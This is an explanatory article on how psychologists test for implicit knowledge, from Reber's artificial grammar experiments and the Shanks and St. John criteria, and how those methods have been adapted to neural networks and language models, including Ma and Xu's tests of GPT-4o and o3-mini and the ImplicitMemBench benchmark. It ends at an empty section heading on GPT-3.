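# Testing neural networks for knowledge they cannot report: adapting the methods of human implicit-learning research

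## How do psychologists test for knowledge that people cannot report?

Implicit knowledge affects what a subject does, but the subject cannot report it. The usual example is a first language. Nick Ellis (2008), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge About Language*, describes a young child who says she does not know how to form a plural but easily answers "two wugs" when shown one "wug" and then another. Psychologists have tested for this sort of knowledge in the laboratory since the 1960s, and researchers have more recently begun to run the same tests on neural networks, especially language models. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a language model by changing its weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge body of writing, and they usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.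 A user prompts the model with a piece of text, such as a question, and the model continues it one fragment at a time.

### Reber's grammar experiment

The term "implicit learning" comes from Arthur Reber, who published the founding experiment in 1967. As a graduate student in the early 1960s, he met the psychologist George Miller, who was working with Noam Chomsky on formal grammars, mathematical rule systems meant to describe human language. According to *Implicit Learning*, a chapter by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, Miller and Reber were troubled by the question of how people could acquire such grammars, if they use them to speak. The grammars seemed too complex for a newborn to learn, and one answer was that they must be built into the brain. Reber instead tried to study the learning in the laboratory, with a grammar small enough to teach in one sitting.

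His method, artificial grammar learning, uses a finite-state grammar, which can be drawn as points joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down the letters produces a grammatical string. In one grammar that Reber and others used in later studies, MTTV and VXVRXVT are grammatical, but MXVT is not (Perruchet, 2008, *Implicit Learning*).

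Subjects first memorised a set of grammatical strings without being told that the strings followed rules. The experimenter then told them that a complex set of rules governed the order of the letters, but not what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that they got 69% right, where chance is 50%. Many later experiments have repeated the finding. The textbook account in Macmillan's *Implicit Learning* puts the usual score at 60–70% when the ungrammatical strings break the rules in only one letter.

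The subjects could not state the rules, but Reber concluded, after years of asking for introspections, that they could put a small but solid body of knowledge into words, though not all they knew. He did not test this formally. Mathews and colleagues did so in 1989 by asking subjects every ten trials to give full spoken instructions for classifying the strings, then giving transcripts to people who had never studied any strings. These people scored well above chance, so the instructions had real content, but they always scored below the subjects who gave them. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, instead used each subject's stated rules directly to simulate classification. The simulated classifications were 53% correct, compared with 63% for the subjects themselves.

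That difference of ten points is a dissociation, a result in which performance shows knowledge that a test of report or awareness does not. In the indirect test, the subject classifies strings, and the experimenter infers from the answers that the subject has learned something about the grammar. Few people dispute this inference, since a subject who classifies above chance must have learned something. In the direct test, the subject is asked to state the rules themselves. Inferring from a failure here that the subject has no conscious knowledge is much weaker, because it assumes that the test would have detected such knowledge. Most of the quarrel over implicit learning concerns that assumption.

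### Two demands on a test of awareness

Shanks and St. John (1994) gave the most influential statement of the difficulty in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning from several kinds of experiment and found it inadequate in all of them. An awareness test is any measure meant to show whether subjects can report the knowledge or know that they have it. Shanks and St. John set two conditions that such a test must meet before a subject's failure on it counts as evidence that the knowledge is unconscious.

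They call the first one the information criterion. The experimenter must look for the information that actually produces the subject's performance. Suppose the experimenter believes that subjects improve by learning some information I, asks them about I, and finds that they cannot report it. If the subjects in fact improved by learning something else, I*, that is correlated with I, they may be fully aware of I*, but the experimenter will not find out because the scoring treats I* as irrelevant.

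This objection applies to studies of grammar learning. A finite-state grammar makes some pairs of neighbouring letters common, others rare and others impossible, so a person who has only noticed which pairs occur can classify strings fairly well without understanding the diagram behind them. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, trained some subjects on whole strings and others only on the separate letter pairs, and the two groups classified new strings about equally well. In another experiment, the letter pairs that subjects could consciously recognise appeared sufficient to account for their scores. Reber and a colleague had observed in 1978 that much of what their subjects could say concerned permissible and impermissible pairs, but they did not count this conscious knowledge because they were looking for rules.

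Subjects learn a little about where letter pairs can appear, as well as the pairs themselves. When Perruchet and Pacteau made ungrammatical strings entirely out of legal pairs in illegal positions, subjects judged them very poorly but still better than chance. Direct questions can reveal this knowledge too. In 1984, Dulany and colleagues had subjects mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks predicted classification scores with no significant error. In the 1991 study by Dienes and colleagues, the dissociation depended on the choice of direct test. The rules subjects stated freely fell short of their performance, while their judgements about isolated parts of strings were enough to account for it. Paul Reber and colleagues caution that a healthy person who studies letter strings will naturally remember some of them, and a question about fragments may pick up this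 memory even if it plays no part in classification.

The second condition, the sensitivity criterion, requires that the awareness test detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. If it is less sensitive than the performance test, conscious knowledge will affect performance but go undetected by the awareness test. Free report is known to be insensitive, because people leave out what they hold with little confidence or think too trivial to mention. Shanks and St. John doubt that anyone can prove a test exhaustive, so they recommend the more practical course of making the two tests as alike as possible in materials and setting. They would have the tests differ only in their instructions, which in the awareness test should press subjects to retrieve everything they can.

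They apply both conditions to a well-known 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. A target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and subjects pressed the matching button as fast as they could. Trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over 4,608 of these final trials, subjects became faster, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule. Yet nobody could report a rule or even say which earlier trials mattered. The experimenters counted subjects as aware only if they could give a complete sequence of four positions and its outcome. But trial 6 alone helped predict trial 7, because a target in one particular quarter on trial 6 made two of the quarters twice as likely as the other two on trial 7. A subject who noticed only this would respond faster but still be counted as unaware.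 The reports may also have been a less sensitive test of knowledge, because subjects gave them without the task cues that were present when they responded to the targets.

Motivation also affects the results of these tests. Reed and Johnson found in 1994 that people who had learned such a sequence could not tell it from new ones in a recognition test. Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure five years later, paid a small sum for each correct decision, and found very high recognition. Perruchet suspects that the earlier subjects had not made the effort. People can forget what they knew if they are questioned after the learning phase, but questioning them during it changes what they notice. In a conditioning study that Shanks and St. John cite, subjects appeared to be aware of 18% of the relationships when questioned only afterwards, and of 77% when they also had to estimate their awareness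 during learning. Short awareness tests also have weak statistical power, so people may score at chance only because the experimenter asked too few questions.

### Guesses, confidence and the response criterion

Dienes and his colleagues asked whether people know that they have the knowledge. A person who can pick out legal letter pairs when pressed has knowledge of them, but may not be aware of having it. Dienes and Berry borrow a distinction from research on subliminal perception. Knowledge lies below the objective threshold if the subject scores at chance on a direct test of it. It lies below the subjective threshold if the subject scores above chance but lacks metaknowledge, or knowledge about the knowledge. They think this second sense is closer to what ordinary people mean by "unconscious", and they give two tests for it, both of which require the subject to rate his or her confidence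 in each answer. The guessing criterion is met if the answers that the subject calls guesses are right more often than chance allows, which means that the subject knows more than he or she believes. By the zero-correlation criterion, knowledge is implicit if, across all answers, the subject is no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

Suppose that a subject classifies 100 strings, calls 40 of the answers guesses and is sure of the other 60. Of the 40 guesses, 26 are right. Chance would give 20 right on average, and the probability of getting 26 or more is about 0.04. This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so the subject narrowly meets the guessing criterion, although a two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme results below 20, would double the probability. The zero-correlation criterion depends on the other 60 answers. If 39 of them are right, accuracy is 65%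 in both groups, so confidence is unrelated to accuracy and the subject meets this criterion too. If 48 are right, accuracy is 80% when the subject is sure and 65% when guessing, so the subject fails the zero-correlation criterion despite meeting the guessing criterion.

Now take the case of 48 and suppose that the subject has no unconscious knowledge at all. On 28 of the 40 "guesses" there was nothing to go on, and luck gave 14 right answers. On the remaining 12 the subject consciously noticed a familiar pair of letters, which pointed the right way each time, but felt that this was too little to deserve the word "sure". Fourteen and twelve make 26. The subject has a cautious response criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before giving an answer such as "yes" or "sure". A bolder person with exactly the same knowledge would have called those 12 answers sure, and the effect would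 vanish:

| Response criterion | Called guesses | Right among guesses | Called sure | Right among sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 26 (65%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Bold | 28 | 14 (50%) | 72 | 60 (83%) |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, puts this in general terms. Imagine that every string produces some feeling of familiarity, which varies from string to string and runs higher on average for grammatical ones, with a good deal of overlap. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′. The response criterion is the level of familiarity above which the subject says "grammatical". If H is the share of grammatical strings the subject accepts and F the share of ungrammatical strings the subject wrongly accepts, then

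d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A subject who accepts 69% of the grammatical strings and 31% of the others has a d′ of about 1. So does a more reluctant subject who accepts 50% and 16%. They can tell the strings apart equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes.

The calculation works because the experimenter knows which strings are grammatical and can count the errors. When a person says "guess", the experimenter has no such record of whether the person was really guessing. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, makes this point about vision studies in which the experimenter keeps only the trials where people report that they have "not seen" a briefly shown image, and treats the image on those trials as unconscious. Nobody can independently check whether the image was conscious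 on a given trial, so nobody can count how often a person said "not seen" of something faintly seen. The person's sensitivity to his or her own state therefore cannot be separated from caution in reporting it. Schmidt extends the argument to memory experiments, and it applies equally to guesses about grammar. He would keep the ratings but have researchers compare performance across all levels of the scale, preferably while deliberately varying the strength of the stimulus, instead of analysing only the lowest level and taking its label literally.

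The zero-correlation criterion is the better of the two because it uses all the ratings, but it too depends on how people use the scale. In 1997, Dienes and Altmann replaced the letters in strings with new ones, then asked subjects to classify the strings and rate their confidence from 50 (a complete guess) to 100. They found no correlation between confidence and accuracy. Tunney and Shanks got the same result with that scale, but when they offered only two levels of confidence, subjects were reliably more confident in their correct answers across several experiments. Later confidence measures go further than d′ in trying to separate self-knowledge from caution.

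Confidence ratings also cannot show whether people know the basis of their judgements. Native speakers are often certain that a sentence is ungrammatical but unable to say why. Because their confidence follows their accuracy, none of this knowledge is implicit by the zero-correlation criterion. Dienes and Berry accept that people may know that they know something without knowing what it is, and that confidence ratings test only whether they know that they know it.

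### Bets, and instructions to avoid what one has learned

In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed post-decision wagering, in which subjects give an answer and then bet money that it is correct. Subjects who know that an answer is good should bet high, while those who have the knowledge without being aware of it will bet low and win less than they could have. The bets give people a financial reason to use what they know, and subjects don't need to understand a question about their own awareness. But bets seem to agree closely with ordinary confidence ratings, as Schmidt notes, which suggests that they share some of the same weaknesses. A person who hates losing will bet little even on a hunch they are fully aware of, so a low bet can reflect a cautious response criterion rather than a lack of awareness.

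The process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991, requires no ratings. It tests whether people can control what they have learned. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans applied it in 2001 to a task in which a target moves around a screen in a hidden sequence and people press the key for each position, getting faster as they learn. Afterwards, subjects were asked to produce sequences of their own, either reproducing what they had seen and filling in with whatever came to mind ("inclusion") or avoiding it ("exclusion"). A person who consciously knows the sequence can leave it out. But one group, for whom each new target had appeared immediately after the last key press, produced pieces of the training sequence just as often when trying to avoid it as when trying to reproduce it, and more often than a baseline predicted.

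This is a very direct demonstration, but it has not replicated well. Wilkinson and Shanks repeated the procedure in 2004 and found that subjects produced more of the training sequence under inclusion than under exclusion, which indicates some control. In three experiments with longer training than the original, subjects never produced pieces of the sequence more often than baseline under exclusion. Perruchet points out that the rate did not fall below baseline either, as it should have if subjects could keep out everything they had learned.

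### The dispute over whether implicit learning exists

Psychologists still disagree about whether people learn anything in these experiments without being aware of it, but replications favour the sceptics. Usually a first study reports learning without awareness and a stricter one does not find it. In 2008, Perruchet looked back over forty years of work and could name no procedure that reliably produces a dissociation between performance and awareness, whether the experimenter uses recognition tests, confidence ratings or exclusion instructions.

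He also warns against concluding that awareness is necessary for learning. Nobody can prove that learning without awareness never happens, and no test measures only one process. If practice makes a string easier to read, the subject may call it familiar for that reason and pass a recognition test, even though the test was meant to detect conscious knowledge. Failing to find a dissociation therefore proves as little as finding one in a badly controlled experiment. Perruchet thinks a narrower claim is safe: people can be influenced by what they have learned without intending to use it. He and Vinter guided adults in drawing circles in a way that reversed their usual pairing of starting point and direction. The adults' free drawing changed for a long time afterwards, and even those who had noticed the pattern would have had no reason to follow it.

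Defenders of implicit learning rely more on evidence from patients with amnesia. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that contains the hippocampus, leaves people unable to form new memories of facts and events. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire nevertheless found in 1992 that such patients learn artificial grammars normally, and Paul Reber and colleagues treat this as important support for a separate learning system. Shanks and St. John think that much of the evidence from amnesia concerns whether patients remember the study session, rather than whether they are aware of what they learned. A patient who has forgotten the session may still be aware of what it taught, just as most people know what a lemon tastes like but cannot remember learning it. The patients' scores show that they can learn a grammar without remembering the session, which is a good reason to believe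 in two kinds of memory but does not establish that the patients are unaware of what they know.

Researchers disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Shanks and St. John take knowledge to be conscious until someone shows otherwise. Arthur Reber argued that unconscious learning should be the default, because animals evolved the ability to learn long before any of them could reflect on it. Dienes and Berry accept neither starting point. In 1997 they conceded that there was not yet convincing evidence, and proposed judging a criterion of awareness by its results. If knowledge below the subjective threshold behaves differently from knowledge above it, for example by transferring less easily to new tasks or being less affected by distraction, then the criterion marks a real boundary, whatever one calls it.

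In 1988, Hayes and Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person on a computer friendly by choosing among twelve attitudes, from very unfriendly to loving. For one group, the computer's attitude was the subject's current choice minus two, with a small random error. For the other, it depended on the subject's previous choice instead. The first group could describe what was going on, but the second could describe very little. Hayes and Broadbent then changed "minus two" to "plus two". Under normal conditions, the change hurt the second group's performance more, but it hurt the first group's more when everyone had to produce random letters or digits at the same time. This pattern would be expected if distraction disables conscious learning but leaves another system untouched. When Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993, the rule change hurt both groups about equally, with or without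 the distraction.

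## What did grammar-learning experiments on neural networks find?

By about 1990, researchers were running grammar-learning tasks on neural networks to build a working model of how people learn, so they judged a network by how closely its behaviour matched human behaviour. These networks could classify strings or predict the next letter, but they could not answer questions, so nobody could look for a dissociation between what they had learned and what they could report. Language models can answer questions, so experimenters can give them both direct and indirect tests.

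### Networks with no means of report

In *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) asked six people to press one of six keys as fast as they could, depending on where a black circle appeared on a screen. Each person did this 60,000 times over 20 sessions. A finite-state grammar chose the positions, but a random position replaced the grammar's choice on 15% of trials. People responded faster to the positions that the grammar allowed, and this advantage grew with practice. By the end, their speed depended on the three previous positions. In interviews afterwards, all six said that they had noticed short alternations between positions but that the sequence had otherwise felt random.

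A second experiment, with six new people and a harder grammar, ended with a more demanding direct test. The experimenters told people that the sequence had a hidden structure and asked them to predict each next position. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The five people with usable data correctly predicted 23–26% of the grammatical positions and 14–20% of the random ones, so they had a little knowledge that they could use on request.

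Cleeremans and McClelland compared the people in the first experiment with a simple recurrent network, which receives one position at a time and predicts the next. At each step, the network also receives a copy of its internal activity from the previous step, so it can retain information about earlier positions if that improves its predictions. The basic network followed the grammar's probabilities too closely and matched the human reaction times poorly. Cleeremans and McClelland then added short-lived effects they had seen in the human data, such as people being quicker to press a key they have just pressed. With these additions, the network accounted for about 81% of the variation in reaction times late in training.

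They thought such a network was a good candidate for modelling implicit learning because it stores everything it learns in its connection weights, and this knowledge can show only in its performance. They also pointed out that it has no mechanism for putting knowledge into words. Its knowledge is therefore implicit by construction. The network would fail any test of report whether or not it had learned anything, so failing one would not be evidence about what it knows.

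Models like this can still help test arguments about people. Cohen, Ivry and Keele found in 1990 that people distracted by counting tones could learn a sequence like 12345, in which each position always has the same successor, but not one like 123132, in which the successor varies. They suggested that there might be two learning mechanisms, one of which needs more attention. Cleeremans and McClelland trained a single network on the same sequences and added random noise to its units to represent the distraction. The noise impaired learning of every sequence and nearly abolished it for the ambiguous one, much as distraction had done in people. So two learning systems are not needed to explain why distraction harms one kind of learning more than another. The simulation did not address the stronger pattern, the reversal that Hayes and Broadbent reported.

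### Feedforward and recurrent networks

*Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dienes's 1992 comparison of network models of grammar learning used 20,000 training examples. People need at most a few hundred to classify new strings above chance, so Alamia and colleagues set out to give people and networks nearly the same amount of practice.

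They recruited 56 people and taught each of them one of four grammars. Grammars A and B were finite-state, like Reber's, and B was more complicated than A. The other two paired letters, for example P with T and N with H, and built the second half of each string from the partners of the letters in the first half. In the context-free grammar the partners came in reverse order, so HTT followed PPN. In the context-sensitive grammar they kept the original order, so TTH followed PPN. The names come from Chomsky's ranking of formal grammars by the power of the machine each requires, which increases from finite-state to context-free to context-sensitive.

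Fifteen people learned each of the first three grammars, and 11 learned the context-sensitive one. Each person judged 480 strings as correct or wrong. After each answer, the string turned green if the person was right and red if not. Unlike Reber's subjects, they tried from the start to tell correct strings from wrong ones, although the experimenters did not tell them that any rules existed.

People took the awareness tests after the 480th string. Those who had learned grammar A or B answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as which letters were likely to come first, which could not appear twice in a row, and which tended to follow X. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, lists the questions. People who had learned the other two grammars had to find the wrong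 letter in each of seven new strings. Everyone then tried to state the rules.

All four groups learned to classify above chance. Three people in the context-free group and three in the context-sensitive group stated the rule correctly, and the same people found the wrong letters. The other 12 people in the context-free group and 8 in the context-sensitive group failed both tests, but their accuracy followed much the same course as that of their whole group. Both versions of the paper print the 12 and the 8 in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because the context-sensitive group had only 11 people. None of the 30 people who had learned A or B could state any part of the rules. On the multiple-choice questions, though, they chose more of the correct letters for A than for B, so specific questions again revealed knowledge that free report had missed.

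Alamia and colleagues also gave people a diagram of the rules to consult while they judged 20 more strings. Accuracy rose, which they took as a sign that people had not been fully aware of the rules before. This is weak evidence, since a complete diagram would also help someone who was already conscious of half the rules.

The networks made one pass through 500 labelled strings and then classified 200 new ones. A feedforward network receives the whole string at once and passes information only from input to output. A recurrent network, like the one Cleeremans and McClelland used, receives one letter at a time and feeds its activity back into itself. For each grammar and type of network, Alamia and colleagues tried 120 combinations of depth and learning rate, then chose the one whose final accuracy was closest to people's. Agreement at the end of training is therefore expected, so the informative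 comparison is between the learning curves, which show how accuracy rose between 100 and 500 strings.

On the context-free and context-sensitive grammars, the recurrent networks' curves did not differ detectably from people's, while the feedforward networks clearly did worse. On grammar A, the recurrent networks again matched people more closely, though not perfectly. On grammar B, people did poorly, and the analysis found no difference between them and either type of network. Alamia and colleagues then trained networks on eight more finite-state grammars from earlier research. The recurrent networks did better than the feedforward networks on all ten finite-state grammars, but their lead was smaller on the more complicated ones.

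Alamia and colleagues argue from these results that recurrent networks are the best model of explicit learning and that feedforward networks capture implicit learning. People knew more about grammar A when they answered the questionnaire, which fits earlier evidence that simple grammars are easier to learn consciously. Recurrent networks also outperform feedforward networks most on simple grammars. On grammar B, which people could say less about, a feedforward network matches human performance as well as a recurrent one. Alamia and colleagues see a parallel in vision research, where some neuroscientists associate the first one-way sweep of signals through the brain with unconscious processing, and feedback with conscious processing.

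But no network answered the questionnaire or anything like it. The argument rests on matching learning curves, and a network could produce a human-looking curve without anything corresponding to awareness. The curves also give the argument only partial support. On grammar B, the feedforward and recurrent networks matched people equally well, so the result gives no reason to prefer a feedforward account of implicit learning. The evidence about human awareness of finite-state grammars comes from A and B alone, because only networks were tested on the other eight.

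The people who failed both awareness tests are a bigger problem for the argument. If feedforward networks capture implicit learning, these people ought to resemble them. In an appendix to the 2019 version, Alamia and colleagues compare the networks with these people only, using accuracy on strings of different lengths. For the context-free grammar, the data favoured a difference between the people and the feedforward networks by more than 3,000 to 1, and favoured no difference between the people and the recurrent networks by about 5 to 1. For the context-sensitive grammar, the data favoured a difference from the feedforward networks by 46 to 1, and the comparison with the recurrent networks was inconclusive. The people who could not report the rule therefore behaved more like the recurrent networks, which are supposed to model explicit learning. Cleeremans and McClelland had earlier proposed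 a recurrent network as a model of implicit learning.

In other simulations, researchers simply label the networks "explicit" or "implicit". One of these, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), imitates a grammar experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which people bet on their answers. People placed advantageous bets only after the experimenters had told them the rules. In the simulation, the "explicit" network goes through the training strings 12 times and the "implicit" one three times. Longer practice may well make a network more accurate, but it is not the same as being told the rules.

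### Asking language models for the rule

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adapted three human experiments for two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, which OpenAI had tuned for explicit reasoning. Newer models have since replaced both, and we don't know whether current models would give the same results. The models learned from examples that stayed in the prompt until the end, without any change to their weights. After the test, Ma and Xu questioned the models about the patterns, so each model took both an indirect and a direct test.

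The plural-marker task comes from Schuler and colleagues, who taught people nine invented nouns such as "mawg". Regular nouns formed their plural with -ka, and each irregular noun had its own ending. In one condition five nouns were regular and four irregular, and in the other three were regular and six irregular. The regular nouns appeared most often, so -ka was the most frequent ending in both conditions. People then gave plurals for six new nouns. Ma and Xu put the nouns into short English stories, ran each model 15 times in each condition, and afterwards asked it how it had decided on its answers and what patterns it had observed.

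| | Use of -ka, five regular nouns | Use of -ka, three regular nouns | Runs that named -ka as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of -ka among the plurals studied | 75.5% | 59.2% | – |
| Human adults | 65.0% | 51.7% | – |
| Human children | 91.7% | 16.9% | – |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% | 10 of 15, then 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% | none |

Adults used -ka a little less often than it had occurred in the material, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. o3-mini behaved similarly. Children came close to applying a rule in one condition and abandoning it in the other. GPT-4o's use of -ka also depended strongly on the number of regular nouns, but it used -ka less than the children did in both conditions.

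Only the model that used the regular ending more could name it. In the condition with three regular nouns, the o3-mini runs that recognised the regular ending also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.66. The averages do not show whether any run used -ka consistently but failed to name it. With five regular nouns, if the ten runs that named -ka used it every time, the other five must have used it on about 27% of trials to produce the overall average, which is not far above the 20% expected from choosing randomly among the five endings. If the ten used it less consistently, the other five used it more, and some of them may have had knowledge that they did not report.

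GPT-4o looks more like a case of dissociation, because with five regular nouns it chose -ka 41.7% of the time but never identified it correctly. Shanks and St. John's information criterion is a reason for caution, because some GPT-4o runs described both -ka and -po as regular. A run that followed such a rule would use -ka part of the time, and its report would accurately describe its own behaviour despite being wrong about the language.

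### Exact matching in the word-order task

Valian and Coulson devised the second task in 1988. Each sentence has two phrases, each made of a marker word followed by a content word. In one version the marker "alt" goes only with one set of six content words and "erd" only with another set of six, so "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are both correct. A second version has twice as many markers and half as many content words, which makes each marker less frequent. People studied 24 sentences, then judged 96 in four rounds without feedback. They almost never accepted a sentence whose words were of the wrong type or in the wrong order. But of the 24 sentences in which markers went with the wrong content words, they accepted about 12 in the first version and 19 in the second.

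Ma and Xu found that o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, correct or not. Half of the sentences were correct, so its score must have been close to chance. When asked how it had judged them, the model answered in many runs that it had found no general rule and had accepted a sentence only if it exactly matched one of the examples. This account fits its behavior. Each version of the language allows 72 correct sentences, and the model studied 24 of them. That leaves 48, which is also the number of correct sentences in the test. If the test used those 48, a model that accepted only exact matches would reject all of them.

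In signal detection terms, o3-mini had an extremely strict response criterion. Because it answered "incorrect" almost every time, its answers reveal very little about whether it could tell good sentences from bad. Reber's subjects knew before classifying the strings that rules governed them, but the prompt for o3-mini didn't mention rules, so it could reasonably have taken "correct" to mean "among the examples". Ma and Xu later gave o3-mini some incorrect sentences, told it they were incorrect and asked it to fix them. It fixed almost all of them by referring to the examples. The direct questions therefore brought out information about the language that had not affected the classifications, which is the reverse of the usual human result.

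GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, so it must have rejected every sentence that paired a marker with the wrong content word. Yet in the questions afterwards it consistently failed to say which markers belonged with which content words, and it could fix only errors of order and word type. By Ma and Xu's figures, its classifications showed more knowledge than its answers did, although they describe the answers as mirroring the classifications. This gap is the clearest sign of a dissociation in any of the three experiments.

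It is still not a strong one. To reject "alt hift", the model only has to detect that this pair never occurs in the examples. It can do this without learning which set of words goes with which marker, just as people can classify Reber's strings from their letter pairs without knowing the grammar. Fixing a sentence is also harder than rejecting it. Shanks and St. John would want the two tests to be as similar as possible, for example by having the model choose between "alt deech" and "alt hift" and explain its choice.

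### The finite-state grammars again

In their last experiment, Ma and Xu tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on grammars A and B from Alamia and colleagues. They showed the models 120 strings, half of them ungrammatical, instead of 480, and gave feedback after every judgement. Both models became more accurate over the six blocks, and both did better on A than on B, as people had. GPT-4o was generally somewhat more accurate than o3-mini. Ma and Xu then asked the models the seven questions from the human questionnaire, without the multiple-choice options. The models also answered these better for A than for B.

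Ma and Xu call the questionnaire a test of implicit knowledge, although Alamia and colleagues had used the same questions to measure explicit knowledge. "Explicit" is the better label, because somebody who can say which letters tend to follow X is reporting a fact about the grammar. The questionnaire is therefore a direct test, and correct answers count against the view that the knowledge is implicit. Ma and Xu use "implicit" to mean that the models picked up patterns from examples without instruction in the rules. They suggest that tuning for reasoning may have helped o3-mini with this kind of learning in the plural task. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini often worked out the rule and applied it, since it could often name the rule afterwards.

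### Reports made with the examples still in view

Apart from GPT-4o's difficulty with the marker words, report and performance mostly rose and fell together in these experiments, so there is little sign of the dissociation that Reber described in people. This is not strong evidence that the models were reporting the knowledge they had used. A complicated grammar makes strings harder to classify and rules harder to describe, so both scores would fall on grammar B even if the model used separate processes to classify strings and answer questions. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because Ma and Xu treated repeated runs of one model as separate participants.

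The more basic difficulty is that a question after the test may prompt a new analysis. The people who filled in the questionnaire could not look back at the strings, but a language model can draw on the whole conversation, including the examples, when it answers. If o3-mini names -ka as the regular ending, it may have compared the endings in the stories only when asked. This seems to have happened in the word-order task, where it referred to the examples when making its corrections. The usual worry about human awareness tests is that they miss conscious knowledge. Here the test may produce reportable knowledge that the model did not have in that form during the task, and so hide a real dissociation.

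Researchers could check for this by giving the same examples to a fresh copy of the model and asking it for the rule without testing it first. If the copy described the rule just as well, the original model's description would be poor evidence of how it had classified the strings. If the original described it better, that would suggest that taking the test had helped, though the model might have drawn on its test answers, which are also part of the conversation.

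## Does it matter whether a model learned a rule in training or from its prompt?

Reber's subjects had only their memory of the strings once the test began, but Ma and Xu's models still had the examples in their context window, the text that a model can draw on while it writes. This was more like letting a person keep the study sheet during the interview.

Models can put a rule into words when they learn it from examples in a prompt. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2026 paper on learning from prompts, describes an experiment in which Honovich and colleagues showed models pairs of inputs and outputs and asked them to write an instruction for the task. The researchers scored each instruction by carrying it out on new inputs.

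The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. For each example, a training program changes the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. After thousands of these steps, the experimenter opens a new conversation that contains only the question. The model may have memorised some of the examples, as people do, but it cannot look them up, so whatever it writes about the rule has to come from its weights.

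An experiment that copies Reber's conditions therefore has to teach the rule by fine-tuning and keep the examples out of the test prompt. Neither of two well-known sets of tests, ImplicitMemBench and ArticulateRules, does both.

### ImplicitMemBench and the word "unconscious"

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed *ImplicitMemBench* to measure what they call unconscious behavioural adaptation. Each of its 300 items is a conversation of roughly 500 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). The conversation opens with a learning phase, continues with unrelated or misleading talk, and ends with a test in which only the model's first response counts.

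A hundred items test procedural memory. The model learns an unfamiliar procedure, such as a tool that takes its inputs in reverse order, and has to use it after up to 15 unrelated exchanges. Another hundred imitate classical conditioning. In the sample item, a user asks for diagnostics three times, and each time a tool called analyzer_v1 returns an error. After two unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics again, and the model should give a warning or choose a different tool. The last hundred test priming. The model reads an evocative passage, such as one about the deep sea, and later proposes product names. In a control run, it reads a dull technical passage instead. A second model then rates how strongly the names reflect the theme.

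DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 17 models tested, with 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B with 64.1% and GPT-5 with 63.0%. Five doctoral students each scored 100%. These totals are hard to interpret because they average two measures of accuracy with a rating. DeepSeek-R1 got 76.3% on procedures and 69.7% on conditioning, but its priming score of 49.9 lowered its total to 65.3%. The priming score measures how strongly the passage influenced the model, on a scale whose top band ends at 95, so the students' 100% must mean something else. It is also unclear why a product name that evokes the deep sea more strongly should count as a better one.

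Qin and colleagues most emphasize the gap between inhibition (17.6%) and preference (75.0%), each an average over three kinds of conditioning task. Models rarely learned to avoid jargon that had confused the user (4%) or to distrust a tool (21%), but usually learned which directory to use (72%) and when to be brief (83%). Qin and colleagues conclude that models learn well from positive reinforcement and badly from negative. The brevity items do not fit this conclusion, because they also rely on negative feedback. The user complains about extra information, and the model has to stop offering it.

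The experiments don't justify the word "unconscious" either. The learning phase of a procedural item states the rule and gives one to three examples, and the brevity items include hints about when to keep answers short. Reber's results would not have been called implicit learning if he had first shown participants his diagram. The experiments also don't test awareness. Each item ends with the model's first response, and nobody asks the model what the procedure was or which tool kept failing. Whether it passes or fails, the model might be able to state the rule perfectly. If a model could name analyzer_v1 as the faulty tool but ran it anyway, it would have knowledge that it could report but did not act on, which is the reverse of implicit knowledge.

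One of the checks by Qin and colleagues suggests that some failures are of this sort. They put the critical rule or pairing into an external memory by hand, so that the model had it available during the test. DeepSeek-R1 hardly improved on procedures (76.3% to 77.0%) or conditioning (69.7% to 70.0%), so missing information probably hadn't caused its failures. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 35.7% to 76.0% on conditioning. Qin and colleagues take the uneven gains as evidence that implicit memory involves more than retrieval. A simpler reading is that the benchmark measures whether a model applies something from earlier in the conversation without a reminder. That is useful to know about an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model could have reported what it applied.

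### GPT-3 and the rules it could not describe

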